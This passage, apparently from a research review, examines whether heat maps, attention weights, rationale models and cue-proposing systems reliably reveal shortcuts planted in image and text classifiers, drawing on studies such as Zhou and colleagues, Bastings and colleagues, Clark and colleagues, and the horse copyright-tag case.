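- a watermark with "IMG" and four random digits.

### Where the attribution should fall

A heat map's score is the share of its total absolute attribution that falls in the changed region. For a nearly perfect model trained with $r = 0.5$, this share should be close to 1.

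Zhou and colleagues combine the regions of all the changes that any class could have received, and use the combined region for every picture. Counting only the region changed in each picture could lead a tester to reject an accurate map. For example, suppose positive pictures have a watermark along the top edge and negative pictures have one along the bottom. A model could use only the top edge, answering "positive" if there is a mark there and "negative" if there isn't. An accurate map of a negative picture would then highlight the empty top edge, but the tester would count only the bottom edge.

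They argue that earlier benchmarks got this wrong and assumed a ground truth that the model didn't have to follow. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained models to classify backgrounds while an object in the foreground also predicted the label, and expected the object to receive high attribution. But a model could ignore the object and use the background alone. In Adebayo and colleagues' 2020 benchmark of dogs and birds, a model could instead ignore the background, because the animal alone was enough for high accuracy. Cutting out the animal doesn't fix this, because a dog-shaped hole in the background still shows that there was a dog.

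Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, make a similar objection to Zhou and colleagues' own work. A trained model may use only some of the features that the designers planted. In their example, objects were planted in the centre and at the edge of the picture, and a network reached 100% accuracy using only those at the edge. They avoid the problem by setting a network's weights by hand to count the pixels of each colour, so they know exactly what it uses. But hand-built networks may not resemble trained ones, and Zhang and colleagues recommend theirs only as a basic check that a method should pass.

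The objection does little to weaken the bird experiments. The attribution there only has to stay inside the region, not fill it, so an accurate map of a model that uses one corner of the watermark would still score 1. The objection is stronger against studies in which a map should cover the whole cue, such as a blurred background.

### What the heat maps showed

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 models with $r = 0.5$, each on a random pair of similar species and a random type of change. Of these, 70% reached a test accuracy above 95%, and they examined these models with gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP.

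No method consistently put nearly all of its attribution in the right region. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture. A map of random values would have scored 40%. Per pixel, SHAP gave the region about 3.3 times as much weight as the rest, which might be enough to draw a user's eye to the right area. But almost a third of the attribution fell on pixels unrelated to the label, and the results depended heavily on the type of change.

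The maps were also better at marking a watermark than at marking the place where one was missing. LIME, for example, can hide a watermark and record the effect, but it can't add one to a picture that lacks it. A user who asks why a model gave a negative answer may therefore get a misleading map, even if the maps for positive answers are good.

As a model's accuracy rises during training, the share of attribution in the region of the planted change should also rise, because the model must be using that change more. This happened consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. For the other combinations, the trend was slight or noisy.

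In another 120 runs, the researchers varied $r$ from 0.5 to 1. When $r$ is above 0.5, the bird is informative as well, and an accurate map may divide its attribution between the bird and the change. To decide what division is reasonable, they used the Shapley value, the rule from game theory on which SHAP is based. Let $a(M)$ be the accuracy with only the changed region, $a(O)$ the accuracy with only the rest of the picture, and $a(M,O)$ the accuracy with both. With neither, accuracy is 0.5. The credit due to the changed region is

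$$v(M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,(a(M) - 0.5) + (a(M,O) - a(O))\,\big]$$

For a perfect classifier, $a(M)$ and $a(M,O)$ are both 1, while $a(O)$ can't exceed $r$. The total credit is 0.5, so the region's share is at least $1.5 - r$. At $r = 0.8$, at least 70% of the attribution should fall on the region. The share SHAP gave to watermarks clearly fell as $r$ rose, as it should. Plain gradients followed the predicted range only on pictures that contained the watermark. For the other four changes, no method showed the trend, including SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

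### Fainter changes

The experiment most relevant to hidden failures varied how visible the change was, which the hospital-tag study had not done for its blur. Zhou and colleagues kept the type and region of the change fixed and trained five models at five levels of visibility. They repeated this four times for each type of change, for a total of 100 runs.

| Change | What varied | Faintest | Most visible |
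|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Width of the blur | 2 pixels | 10 pixels |
| Dimming | Drop in brightness at the centre (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Colour shift | Size of the shift in hue (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Noise | Chance that a pixel is replaced | 2% | 10% |
| Watermark | Font size | 7 pixels | 15 pixels |

An ideal map would score close to 1 at every level, because the score should depend only on whether the model uses the change. SHAP's scores on watermarks improved consistently as the change became easier to see, but the other combinations showed no consistent trend, and no method reliably detected the faint changes. SHAP's improvement is unhelpful in practice because people most need a tool for the artifacts they would overlook. The other results suggest that making a cue easier to see doesn't necessarily make it easier to find with a heat map.

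Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test a debugging tool before using it on the real model, by training models that are certain to use a known feature and checking whether the tool highlights it. This test can rule out a bad tool, but a tool that passes with watermarks may still fail with blur.

In 2026, researchers reported better results from newer tools in tests of this kind. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut at eleven rates and compared the scores from its own concept method with a measure of each model's reliance on the shortcut. The correlation was 0.85 on one image dataset and 0.82 on another. One version of a rival concept method had a correlation of 0.71 on the first and −0.62 on the second, so a user would have drawn opposite conclusions from its scores on the two datasets.

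*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies classifiers that take both an image and a text. Its tool measures how much each prediction depends on the image, the text and their interaction, and flags predictions whose profile is unusual for that model. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged every planted image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. The looser setting caught 81.0% of the text shortcuts, with false alarms on 4.4% to 6.7% of clean inputs. The tool improves on older ones because a user doesn't have to name the cue. But it needs a set of reference inputs that show the model's normal behaviour. If most of those inputs contained the shortcut, relying on it would look normal.

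### Beer reviews and attention weights

Readers may not suspect a cue in text even when it is visible. Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled 12,000 beer reviews as positive or negative. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones, so that only the articles predicted the label.

They trained a network with an attention layer, which gives each word a weight and takes a weighted average of the network's representations of the words. The weights add up to 1, and people often read them as a ranking of which words mattered. The model's accuracy was above 97%, so it must have been using the articles. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention, about what they would have received if every word had equal weight.

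A likely reason is that the network processes the whole review in both directions before it applies attention. By then, its representation of "beer" can already include the fact that "the" came before it. The model can therefore get this information from the representation of almost any word, and the attention weights show which representations it used, not necessarily which word the information came from.

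A further experiment added decoys. The researchers split each review in the middle and made the articles in one half follow the label. In the other half, they replaced all the articles with a single one chosen at random. The first model they trained with the informative articles in the first half put all its attention on those articles, which is ideal, but this result didn't hold when they trained ten more. Over all eleven runs, the informative articles got 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. When the informative articles were in the second half, they got 12.0%, and the decoys got about as much. All of these models were more than 97% accurate, so a user who trained only one could have formed almost any impression of how well attention explains a model's predictions.

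### Rationale models

In a rationale model, a selector picks some words from the text and a classifier makes the prediction from those words alone. Zhou and colleagues tested two versions on the same reviews, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by a smooth approximation to the choice of words. They had the selectors pick between 7% and 15% of the words.

These models did far better than attention. All but one selected articles almost as well as possible. The exception, trained by the smooth approximation at the lowest selection rate, tended to pick the first few words of each review, whatever they were. With decoys present, the models still selected almost only articles, but they left out some informative ones and included decoys, especially the version trained by reinforcement learning. A reader would have concluded that the decoys influenced the prediction even though the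 classifier was ignoring them.

The design keeps unselected words from reaching the classifier, but the selected words may not be the reason for the answer. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, describe a selector that works out the answer from the full text and then picks the first word for "positive" or the first two words for "negative", so the classifier only has to count the words. They also replaced single words in film reviews with close synonyms and kept the cases where the prediction stayed the same. The selection changed in 33.5% of these cases for one model and 22.6% for another. Graduate students who had seen ten examples then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences and got 45 of 80 right, about what guessing would give.

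Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that selection can create a shortcut even where the data had none. They trained a selector with no incentive to pick useful words, so it picked about 10% of each beer review more or less at random. A classifier trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A classifier trained on full reviews got only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little information about the reviewer's opinion. Liu and colleagues conclude that the first classifier had learned accidental links between the selected words and the label, such as whether the selection included a full stop. Its accuracy didn't carry over to new reviews, so some of the 95% may come from memorised examples. Anyone who looks for shortcuts with a rationale model therefore has to check that the shortcut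 comes from the data and not from the selector.

### A test that keeps the real task

Random labels guarantee that a model uses the planted cue, but they leave it nothing else to learn, whereas real models usually combine a shortcut with genuine evidence. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) kept the original task and added the shortcut to it.

The researchers enlarged three English datasets, two of film reviews and one of toxic comments, by 20% each, using altered copies of each dataset's own examples. The copies contained invented words that determined the label. In the simplest version, "#0" meant one label and "#1" the other. In another, these words determined the label only if a third invented word was also present. In the last, both words appeared and their order determined the label.

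The researchers then tested the models on examples in which only the shortcut predicts the label. Models trained on the enlarged data all scored at least 99.7%, close to the 100% expected if they had learned the shortcut. Those trained on the original data scored 50%, which is no better than chance, as expected. On the ordinary test sets, the shortcut models lost at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the usual test score would not have revealed the shortcut. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this procedure provides a ground truth for what the model relies on, which people's judgments of the important words can't provide.

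Bastings and colleagues scored each tool by the share of shortcut words among its top-ranked words. For a one-word shortcut they checked only the top word, and for a two-word shortcut the top two. They tested the tools on BERT (a widely used language model) and an LSTM (an older type of network that reads text in sequence). The ranges below cover the three datasets.

| Tool | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words | BERT, one word | BERT, two words |
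|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of the vector | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

The figures for Integrated Gradients and LIME come from some of their better settings. With a different reference input, Integrated Gradients fell as low as 0.10 on BERT.

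The two gradient rows use the same gradients but reduce them to scores differently. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which has to be reduced to a single score. Using the list's length as a vector worked almost perfectly on BERT. Using the mean, in which positive and negative entries cancel, gave poor results. Other researchers had recommended against the length because it has no sign, so it can't show whether a word counts for or against a label. On the LSTM, using the length identified only about one word of each two-word shortcut on average.

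Some heat-map tools are therefore good at finding planted shortcuts in text. But the best tool depends on the model and the type of shortcut, so a user who doesn't know the shortcut can't tell which tool to trust. The test is also fairly easy, because the invented words never occur in ordinary text and anyone who saw "#1" highlighted would know something was wrong. Bastings and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

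Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, object that such tests cover only extreme shortcuts. They planted the names of real actors in film reviews, one with praise and another with criticism. This is much closer to a hidden failure, because a name looks normal in a film review. The two names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, but putting the wrong actor into a test review lowered the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, by 33 percentage points. LIME distinguished the planted names from random ones better than Integrated Gradients did. A new method that traces the decision through individual attention components did about as well as LIME overall, and left a wider gap between the scores for planted and random names. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that the new method could mislead when a model processes a sentence properly, because the meaning of the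 whole sentence may collect at the final full stop.

### Proposing cues and checking them

The testers knew the cue in all of these experiments. *UNMASK* starts without a known cue and uses no heat maps. A language model proposes shortcuts the classifier might use, and the system tests whether it does.

The main experiments use MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-4o reads batches of unlabelled pairs and suggests surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any pair. One pattern checks whether the second sentence contains a word from a list of negations. The system can therefore count how often each pattern occurs with each label. It keeps those that are clearly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. On MNLI, removing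 duplicates, faulty code and weak associations reduced 625 suggestions to ten.

The screening test then checks whether the classifier uses each cue, on examples where the cue points to the wrong label. Suppose there are 200 such pairs with a negation and 200 pairs without one. The model wrongly predicts "contradiction" for 60 of the pairs with a negation, and it predicts "contradiction" for 30 of the pairs without one. The two rates are 0.30 and 0.15, and the pooled rate is $90/400 = 0.225$. The test statistic is

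$$z = \frac{0.30 - 0.15}{\sqrt{0.225 \times 0.775 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{200} + \tfrac{1}{200}\right)}} \approx 3.6$$

If the cue made no difference, chance would produce a value this high about once in 6,000 tries. The cut-off is once in 100, so this cue would pass.

Passing is still weak evidence, because sentences with negations may differ from other sentences in many ways. In the final step, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue without changing the correct label. The rule confirms that the cue is gone, and a different language model checks the label. The cue counts as verified if the tested model's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

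On MNLI, all ten cues passed the screening test for both BERT and RoBERTa, a more heavily trained relative of BERT, but the rewrites confirmed nine of them on BERT and only six on RoBERTa. Removing word overlap between the two sentences had the largest effect, lowering the probability of "implies" by about 15 points. Researchers already knew that these models relied on overlap and negation, so finding both again is a good sign for the method.

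The cue with the strongest association in the data, a word like "always" in the first sentence together with one like "never" in the second, raised the odds of "contradiction" tenfold but failed verification on both models. *UNMASK* takes this as evidence that a strong association in the data need not become a shortcut in the model. That is true in general, but this is a poor example because the result leaves open whether the models use the cue. Only 27 rewritten pairs were available, too few to detect a modest effect reliably, and the average fall was 7.4 points, nearly as large as for the verified negation cue.

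In each of two film review datasets, the system found ten strongly associated sentiment words. It could test 13 of these 20 cues and verified none, with average shifts below 1 point. The classifier may still use words like "terrible", because the rewrites had to keep the review negative and so left other negative wording for it to use.

Retraining BERT to depend less on the verified cues raised its accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test set in which word overlap is misleading. On a dataset of toxic comments, the system recovered terms for six of the eight demographic groups that annotators had labelled, without using those labels. After retraining, BERT's accuracy on its worst group was 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in earlier work that used the human labels.

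The rewrites are the weakest part of the method. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 had kept the correct label, but a rewrite can fail to remove the cue. In the worked example in *UNMASK*, the rewrite replaces "no one knows" with "cannot" and "unknown", and the system records the negation as removed because "cannot" isn't on its list of negation words. If the classifier responds to negation in general, such an edit will understate how much it relies on the cue. The method can also overstate this reliance, since the system often removes several cues at once and the measured effect may belong to only one of them.

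The rules also limit what the system can find. A short piece of code can check for a word, a length or a number of shared words, but *UNMASK* acknowledges that such code can't capture topic or style. The house style that distinguished real news articles in Verma's fake-news collection would probably never become a candidate.

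## Watermarks and image brightness: do heat maps reflect the model or the picture?

The best-known success of heat maps involves photographs of horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that applies a linear rule to statistics of small image patches. On PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs with 20 object classes, their test scores for horses were almost equal, at 81.6% and 80.5% average precision.

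For the same photograph, the network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heat map highlighted a photographer's copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed this for almost a decade.

When the researchers removed the tag from the picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse.

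This case became standard evidence that heat maps expose shortcuts. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites it to argue that an explanation of a single test image can reveal such a flaw. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) treats high relevance on the tag as confirmation that another network, trained on the same collection, also used it. That inference assumes that the heat map would not have marked the tag if the network had not used it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Feature salience*.

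### Cats, dogs and a translucent watermark

They trained small convolutional networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. The planted cue was a pale, translucent logo with some text, near the top of the picture. It appeared in three versions of the dataset:

- tied to the class, on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats
- balanced, on half of each
- absent.

For each version, the researchers trained 25 networks, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points, and then tested every network on all three versions. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dog gets a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat, so guessing gives 0.5.

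| Watermark in training | Tested with it tied to the class | Tested with it balanced | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to the class | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained with the tied watermark fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer predicted the class, so they had learned the shortcut. The networks trained with a balanced watermark scored about the same everywhere. A useful heat map should therefore distinguish these two groups. (The scores already do, but only because the researchers knew which cue to rebalance.)

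### Four reasons a watermark might light up

Clark and colleagues considered several possible causes of high importance on the watermark, each of which predicts a different pattern.

| Possible cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| The watermark predicts the class | Importance is highest in networks trained with the tied watermark |
| The network uses the watermark to clean up other features | Importance is also high in networks trained with the balanced watermark |
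| The watermark is new to the network | Importance is high only in networks trained without it |
| The watermark stands out in the picture | Importance is high in all networks whenever the test picture contains it |

They also allowed for a mixture of causes, or for none of these.

The cleaning-up explanation involves what statisticians call a suppressor. Suppose one measurement is $x_1 = s + n$, where $s$ predicts the label and $n$ is unrelated noise, and a second is $x_2 = n$. The best model computes $x_1 - x_2 = s$, so it needs $x_2$ even though $x_2$ alone contains no information about the label. A network might similarly use information about the watermark to recover the part of the animal underneath.

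To measure importance, the researchers made two copies of each of 1,440 test photographs, one with the watermark and one without. They took the absolute value $|a_i|$ of each pixel's attribution, averaged over the colour channels, and computed the relative importance of the watermarked area:

$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{D_w}\sum_{i \in W} |a_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} |a_i|}$$

Here $W$ is the set of $D_w = 1{,}983$ pixels that the watermark covers, and the picture has $D = 16{,}384$ pixels. A value of 2 means that a watermark pixel gets twice the average importance.

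The researchers applied five methods at their default settings: Integrated Gradients; Gradient SHAP, a gradient-based approximation of SHAP; Deconvolution, from which Guided Backprop was developed; and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. LRP-ε divides relevance among a unit's inputs in proportion to their contributions, while LRP-αβ treats contributions that excite the unit separately from those that inhibit it.

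### What the maps followed

These are the average values for cat pictures with the watermark:

| Method | Trained with it tied to the class | Trained with it balanced | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

On the same pictures without the watermark, the values were all between 0.99 and 1.24. Across the three kinds of training, the presence of the watermark in the test picture explained between 45% (Deconvolution) and 67% (LRP-ε) of the variation in relative importance. Whether the watermark had been tied or balanced in training explained 2% to 3%. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied from picture to picture.

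A user who saw the watermark highlighted would therefore have learned very little about whether the network relied on it. The false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found with hospital tags support the same conclusion.

The figure of 2% to 3% makes the maps look slightly worse than they are, because it pools pictures with and without the watermark, and the large difference between those two groups accounts for most of the variation. Judging from the published standard errors, the tied and balanced networks differed on watermarked cats alone by about 0.7 standard deviations with Integrated Gradients and by about one with LRP-αβ. The maps therefore contained some information about what the networks had learned, but a user with only the suspect network has nothing to compare its maps with.

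The heat maps gave the watermark the most importance for the networks trained without it. Clark and colleagues conclude that visual salience was the main cause, though they accept that novelty and information about the class may also have contributed. Novelty deserves more weight than they give it, because a network's output can change sharply in response to a feature that was absent from its training data. These networks scored 0.87 on the balanced test pictures but 0.85 when the watermark was mostly on dogs. Both scores would have been about 0.90 if the watermark had no effect on the output, so it seems to have disturbed the predictions and perhaps pushed them towards "cat". A map that highlighted the watermark may therefore have been right about these networks.

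This defence doesn't work for the networks trained with a balanced watermark. Their scores barely changed between test sets, but their heat maps showed nearly as much importance on the watermark as the maps for the networks that had learned the shortcut.

### Comparison with an edge filter

An edge filter is a useful baseline because it does not use the model. Clark and colleagues used the Laplace filter, which adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself. This gives zero in a uniform area and a large value at a sharp edge. On images of watermarked cats, the filter gave the watermarked area a relative importance of 1.79, which is within the range the attribution methods gave for networks that had learned the shortcut. Using the raw pixel values as a heat map gave 1.40.

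The comparison with edge detectors dates back to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which found that some heat maps looked strikingly similar to an edge detector's output, especially those from Guided Backprop and its variants. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) cites later tests with planted tetrominoes, the shapes from Tetris, in which some attribution methods did worse than edge detectors. Casper and colleagues also used an edge detector as a baseline in tests with planted patches.

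An edge filter with no access to the network can produce a plausible-looking heat map, so a map's plausibility is weak evidence that it reflects the model. Similarity between a method's maps and the filter's output doesn't prove that the method works like an edge filter, because the network may itself rely on edges.

### A model that averages four pixels

A very small model shows how an attribution can copy the picture even when the method works exactly as designed. Suppose the picture has four pixels with brightness 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The model outputs their mean:

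$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4) = 0.5$$

Consider a model that outputs the average brightness of four pixels, whose values are 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5. The gradient is 0.25 for every pixel, so the gradient map is uniform. For this model, Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradient by each pixel's difference from a reference image. With a black reference, the scores are $0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.225$ for the first pixel and 0.025, 0.125 and 0.125 for the others. They correctly add up to the model's output of 0.5, but the map is a dimmer copy of the picture, even though the model treats all the pixels alike.

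Now store the same picture the other way round, with 0 for white and 1 for black. The pixel values become $z_i = 1 - x_i$, and a model that gives the same answers as before is

$$g(z) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{4}(z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_4)$$

Its gradient is −0.25 everywhere. If the reference is still a picture of zeros, it is now white.

| Brightness of pixel | Gradient before | Integrated Gradients before | New pixel value | Integrated Gradients after |
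|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.1 | −0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.9 | −0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

By absolute value, the brightest pixel has gone from most to least important and the darkest from least to most, although neither the picture nor the model's answer has changed. The reversal comes from the change in reference. If the reference were kept black, which is now $z_i = 1$, the original scores would return.

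Integrated Gradients scores mostly reflect the picture when the model is about equally sensitive to every pixel, as it is when the cue is overall brightness. A user looking at the map would probably conclude that the model depends mainly on the first pixel. An intervention test correctly shows that the model depends on overall brightness, because adding 0.1 to every pixel raises the output by 0.1 whatever the picture shows. If the model's output were instead just the value of the second pixel, the original scores would be 0, 0.1, 0 and 0, which correctly identify that pixel.

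### Reversing the colours

Clark and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their cat and dog images. They reversed the colour encoding, so that high numbers meant dark, and trained new networks. These learned the shortcut just as well, and their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.78 when the watermark no longer predicted the class.

Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now assigned less importance to the watermarked area when the pale watermark was present than when it was absent, even for the networks that relied on the watermark. Integrated Gradients also showed a drop for networks trained with the tied or balanced watermark, but no visible change for those trained without it. With absolute values, the Laplace filter gives the same result under both encodings, so these three methods were probably responding more to pixel values than to edges.

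Deconvolution and LRP-αβ were exceptions. They still gave the area more importance when the watermark was present, which suggests that they responded more to edges. For LRP-αβ, the paper first reports this increase under all three kinds of training but later mentions it only for the tied and absent versions. Either way, the increase was not specific to networks that had learned the shortcut.

The choice of reference explains much of the reversal. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) had isolated this effect without any retraining. They subtracted 1 from every pixel of a set of handwritten digits and adjusted the network's first layer to compensate, so that both versions of the network gave identical predictions. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop produced the same maps for both versions, but layer-wise relevance propagation and Integrated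 Gradients with a reference of zero did not. A black reference fixed Integrated Gradients in this case, but when they added a checkerboard pattern to the input and compensated for it in the same way, the checkerboard appeared in the maps.

The five methods are therefore not five independent pieces of evidence. The three whose results reversed were Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε. The first two measured from a reference of zero, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* notes that LRP-ε is also equivalent to multiplying the input by the gradient in some common networks.

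A better reference might help. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) discusses alternatives to a single-colour reference, such as a blurred copy of the picture or an average over many references, but none is neutral. A blurred copy, for example, has roughly the same overall brightness as the original, so the scores in the four-pixel model would add up to about zero, and brightness, the cue the model uses, would receive no net credit.

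### When the cue is brightness itself

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues used overall brightness, which, unlike a watermark, has no location in the image. They took 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and adjusted each to have a standard distribution of brightness. To create the shortcut, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. They made no further changes in the third version.

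The networks trained with the brightness shortcut scored 0.97 when brightness predicted the class in the test pictures, 0.64 when brightness was balanced and 0.87 when all the pictures had standard brightness. The networks trained on balanced pictures scored 0.89 to 0.90 in all three tests. The brightness shortcut was much stronger than the watermark had been.

To measure importance without a location, the researchers gave the networks each picture as separate channels for hue, lightness and saturation. They then calculated the importance of the lightness channel relative to the average of the three:

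$$\mathrm{RIL} = \frac{\sum_i |a_i^L|}{\sum_i \tfrac{1}{3}\left(|a_i^H| + |a_i^L| + |a_i^S|\right)}$$

In the shortcut data, darkness suggests an animal as strongly as brightness suggests a vehicle. If attributions reflected what a network had learned, the importance of lightness should rise for both dark and bright pictures. Instead, with four of the five methods, it rose for bright pictures and fell for dark ones. The pattern was the same whether networks were trained with the shortcut, with balanced brightness or with no manipulation.

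Deconvolution was again the exception. For networks that had learned the shortcut, it gave lightness slightly more importance in both dark and bright pictures than in standard ones. For the other networks, it showed no noticeable difference. This is how a debugging tool should behave, but deconvolution barely distinguished the tied and balanced watermarks on cats, so a user could not have known in advance when to trust it.

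With the remaining methods, the gap between dark and bright pictures was wider for networks that had learned the shortcut, particularly with LRP-αβ, so training had some effect on the heat maps. The size of this effect is unclear because Clark and colleagues report how much of the variation training explained for the watermarks, but not for brightness.

The test was also easier than real debugging in one respect, because lightness had its own input channel where importance could collect. Most image classifiers take red, green and blue values, and brightness is mixed into all three, so a user would have no separate lightness score.

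### How far the result reaches

Clark and colleagues tested one basic type of network on two simple tasks, and their results may not hold for larger networks. They left out plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which did better than other methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They also used default settings, arguing that users usually have no known answer to tune a method against.

A more serious limitation of the watermark experiment is that it discarded the signs of the attributions. The watermark's contribution to the "dog" class should usually be positive if a network uses it as evidence for that class, whereas there is no reason to expect a consistent sign in a network trained on a balanced watermark. When *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* replaced a network's upper layers with random weights, maps from Integrated Gradients still looked similar in absolute value, but with the signs included,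 the correlation fell to zero almost at once. Binder and colleagues cite the loss of signs as one reason a method can appear insensitive to the model when it isn't. Repeating the watermark experiment with signed attributions would be a fairer test, and would show whether users should stop looking at maps of absolute values.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) gives direct evidence that heat maps can also reflect the model. The researchers added shapes to pictures of handwritten digits and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Both were 99% accurate. On the same pictures, plain gradients and Guided Backprop highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In another task, the researchers put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. The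 trained network's map marked only the espresso, whereas an untrained network's map marked both.

These results show that such methods are more than edge filters. But Yona and Greenfeld show example maps and don't measure the effect over a whole test set. Their irrelevant objects were also separate from the relevant ones. A translucent watermark lies on top of the photograph, so a network that ignores the watermark still has to process the pixels it covers. Picking out the one relevant object may be easier than detecting whether a network uses a mark that overlaps the rest of the scene.

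Binder and colleagues argue that the lower layers limit what a network can respond to, and this also applies to Clark and colleagues' networks. They all learned from the same cats and dogs and probably developed similar lower layers that respond to edges, so some resemblance between their heat maps would be accurate. But that resemblance doesn't help a user tell which network has learned the shortcut.

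Part of the disagreement is about what an attribution should describe. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, argue that the field has never properly defined a correct explanation. They think a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, which excludes suppressors. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) instead argues that the right attribution depends on the purpose, because someone asking why a model made a prediction needs a different one from someone studying the underlying data. On that view, a method that marks a suppressor is describing the model correctly. *cc-Shapley* (2026) accepts that marking uninformative features is a problem, but warns against judging features one at a time, since two features can be informative together even if neither is informative on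 its own.

For finding shortcuts, both sides have a point. A developer needs to know what the model uses, but a watermark used only to clean up the picture is harmless, and making the model ignore it could reduce accuracy. A heat map doesn't distinguish this use from a shortcut. The dispute matters less for the watermark experiment, because suppression can't explain why the watermark received the most importance in the networks trained without it.

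### The horse tag again

Clark and colleagues' experiment only loosely matches the horse example, though they present it as a controlled test of that example. They describe their LRP settings as the ones that had highlighted the horse tag, but Lapuschkin and colleagues used those αβ settings for the neural network, whose map highlighted the horse and rider. The map that highlighted the tag came from the Fisher vector classifier, which needed other propagation rules. If salience alone determined the maps, the network's map should have highlighted the tag too. This counts against the strongest version of the salience argument, but the comparison isn't conclusive because the two maps used different rules.

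The original finding also rested on more than the map. Removing the tag and pasting it onto an image of a car showed that the Fisher vector classifier used it. The map drew attention to a corner that people had overlooked for years, and it could do this even if such maps often highlight harmless tags too.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the neural network used a less obvious cue, the padding they had added to make the pictures square. On pictures of aeroplanes, this padding was usually plain blue. People who looked at heat maps for all 20 classes missed the cue, but SpRAy, which groups similar heat maps, revealed it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. A uniform border has no sharp edges for an edge-sensitive method to highlight, so this is better evidence than the horse tag that heat maps can help people find something unexpected.

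Further tests can also show that a cue highlighted in a heat map matters less than it appears to. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), a heat map for a picture of a safe highlighted a band containing a watermark. The researchers switched off, one after another, the 20 most relevant filters that responded to it. These filters had helped the prediction, but the network could still recognise the safe from other features.

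## Comparing the explanations of 24 altered ImageNet models with those of normal ones

Normal networks can produce different heat maps, so a map from one network doesn't show whether that network is unusual. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022, revised 2023) measured this ordinary variation and used it as a baseline. It used 12 normal classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifiers differed only in their random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. It then tested whether explanation tools gave noticeably different results for 24 altered models.

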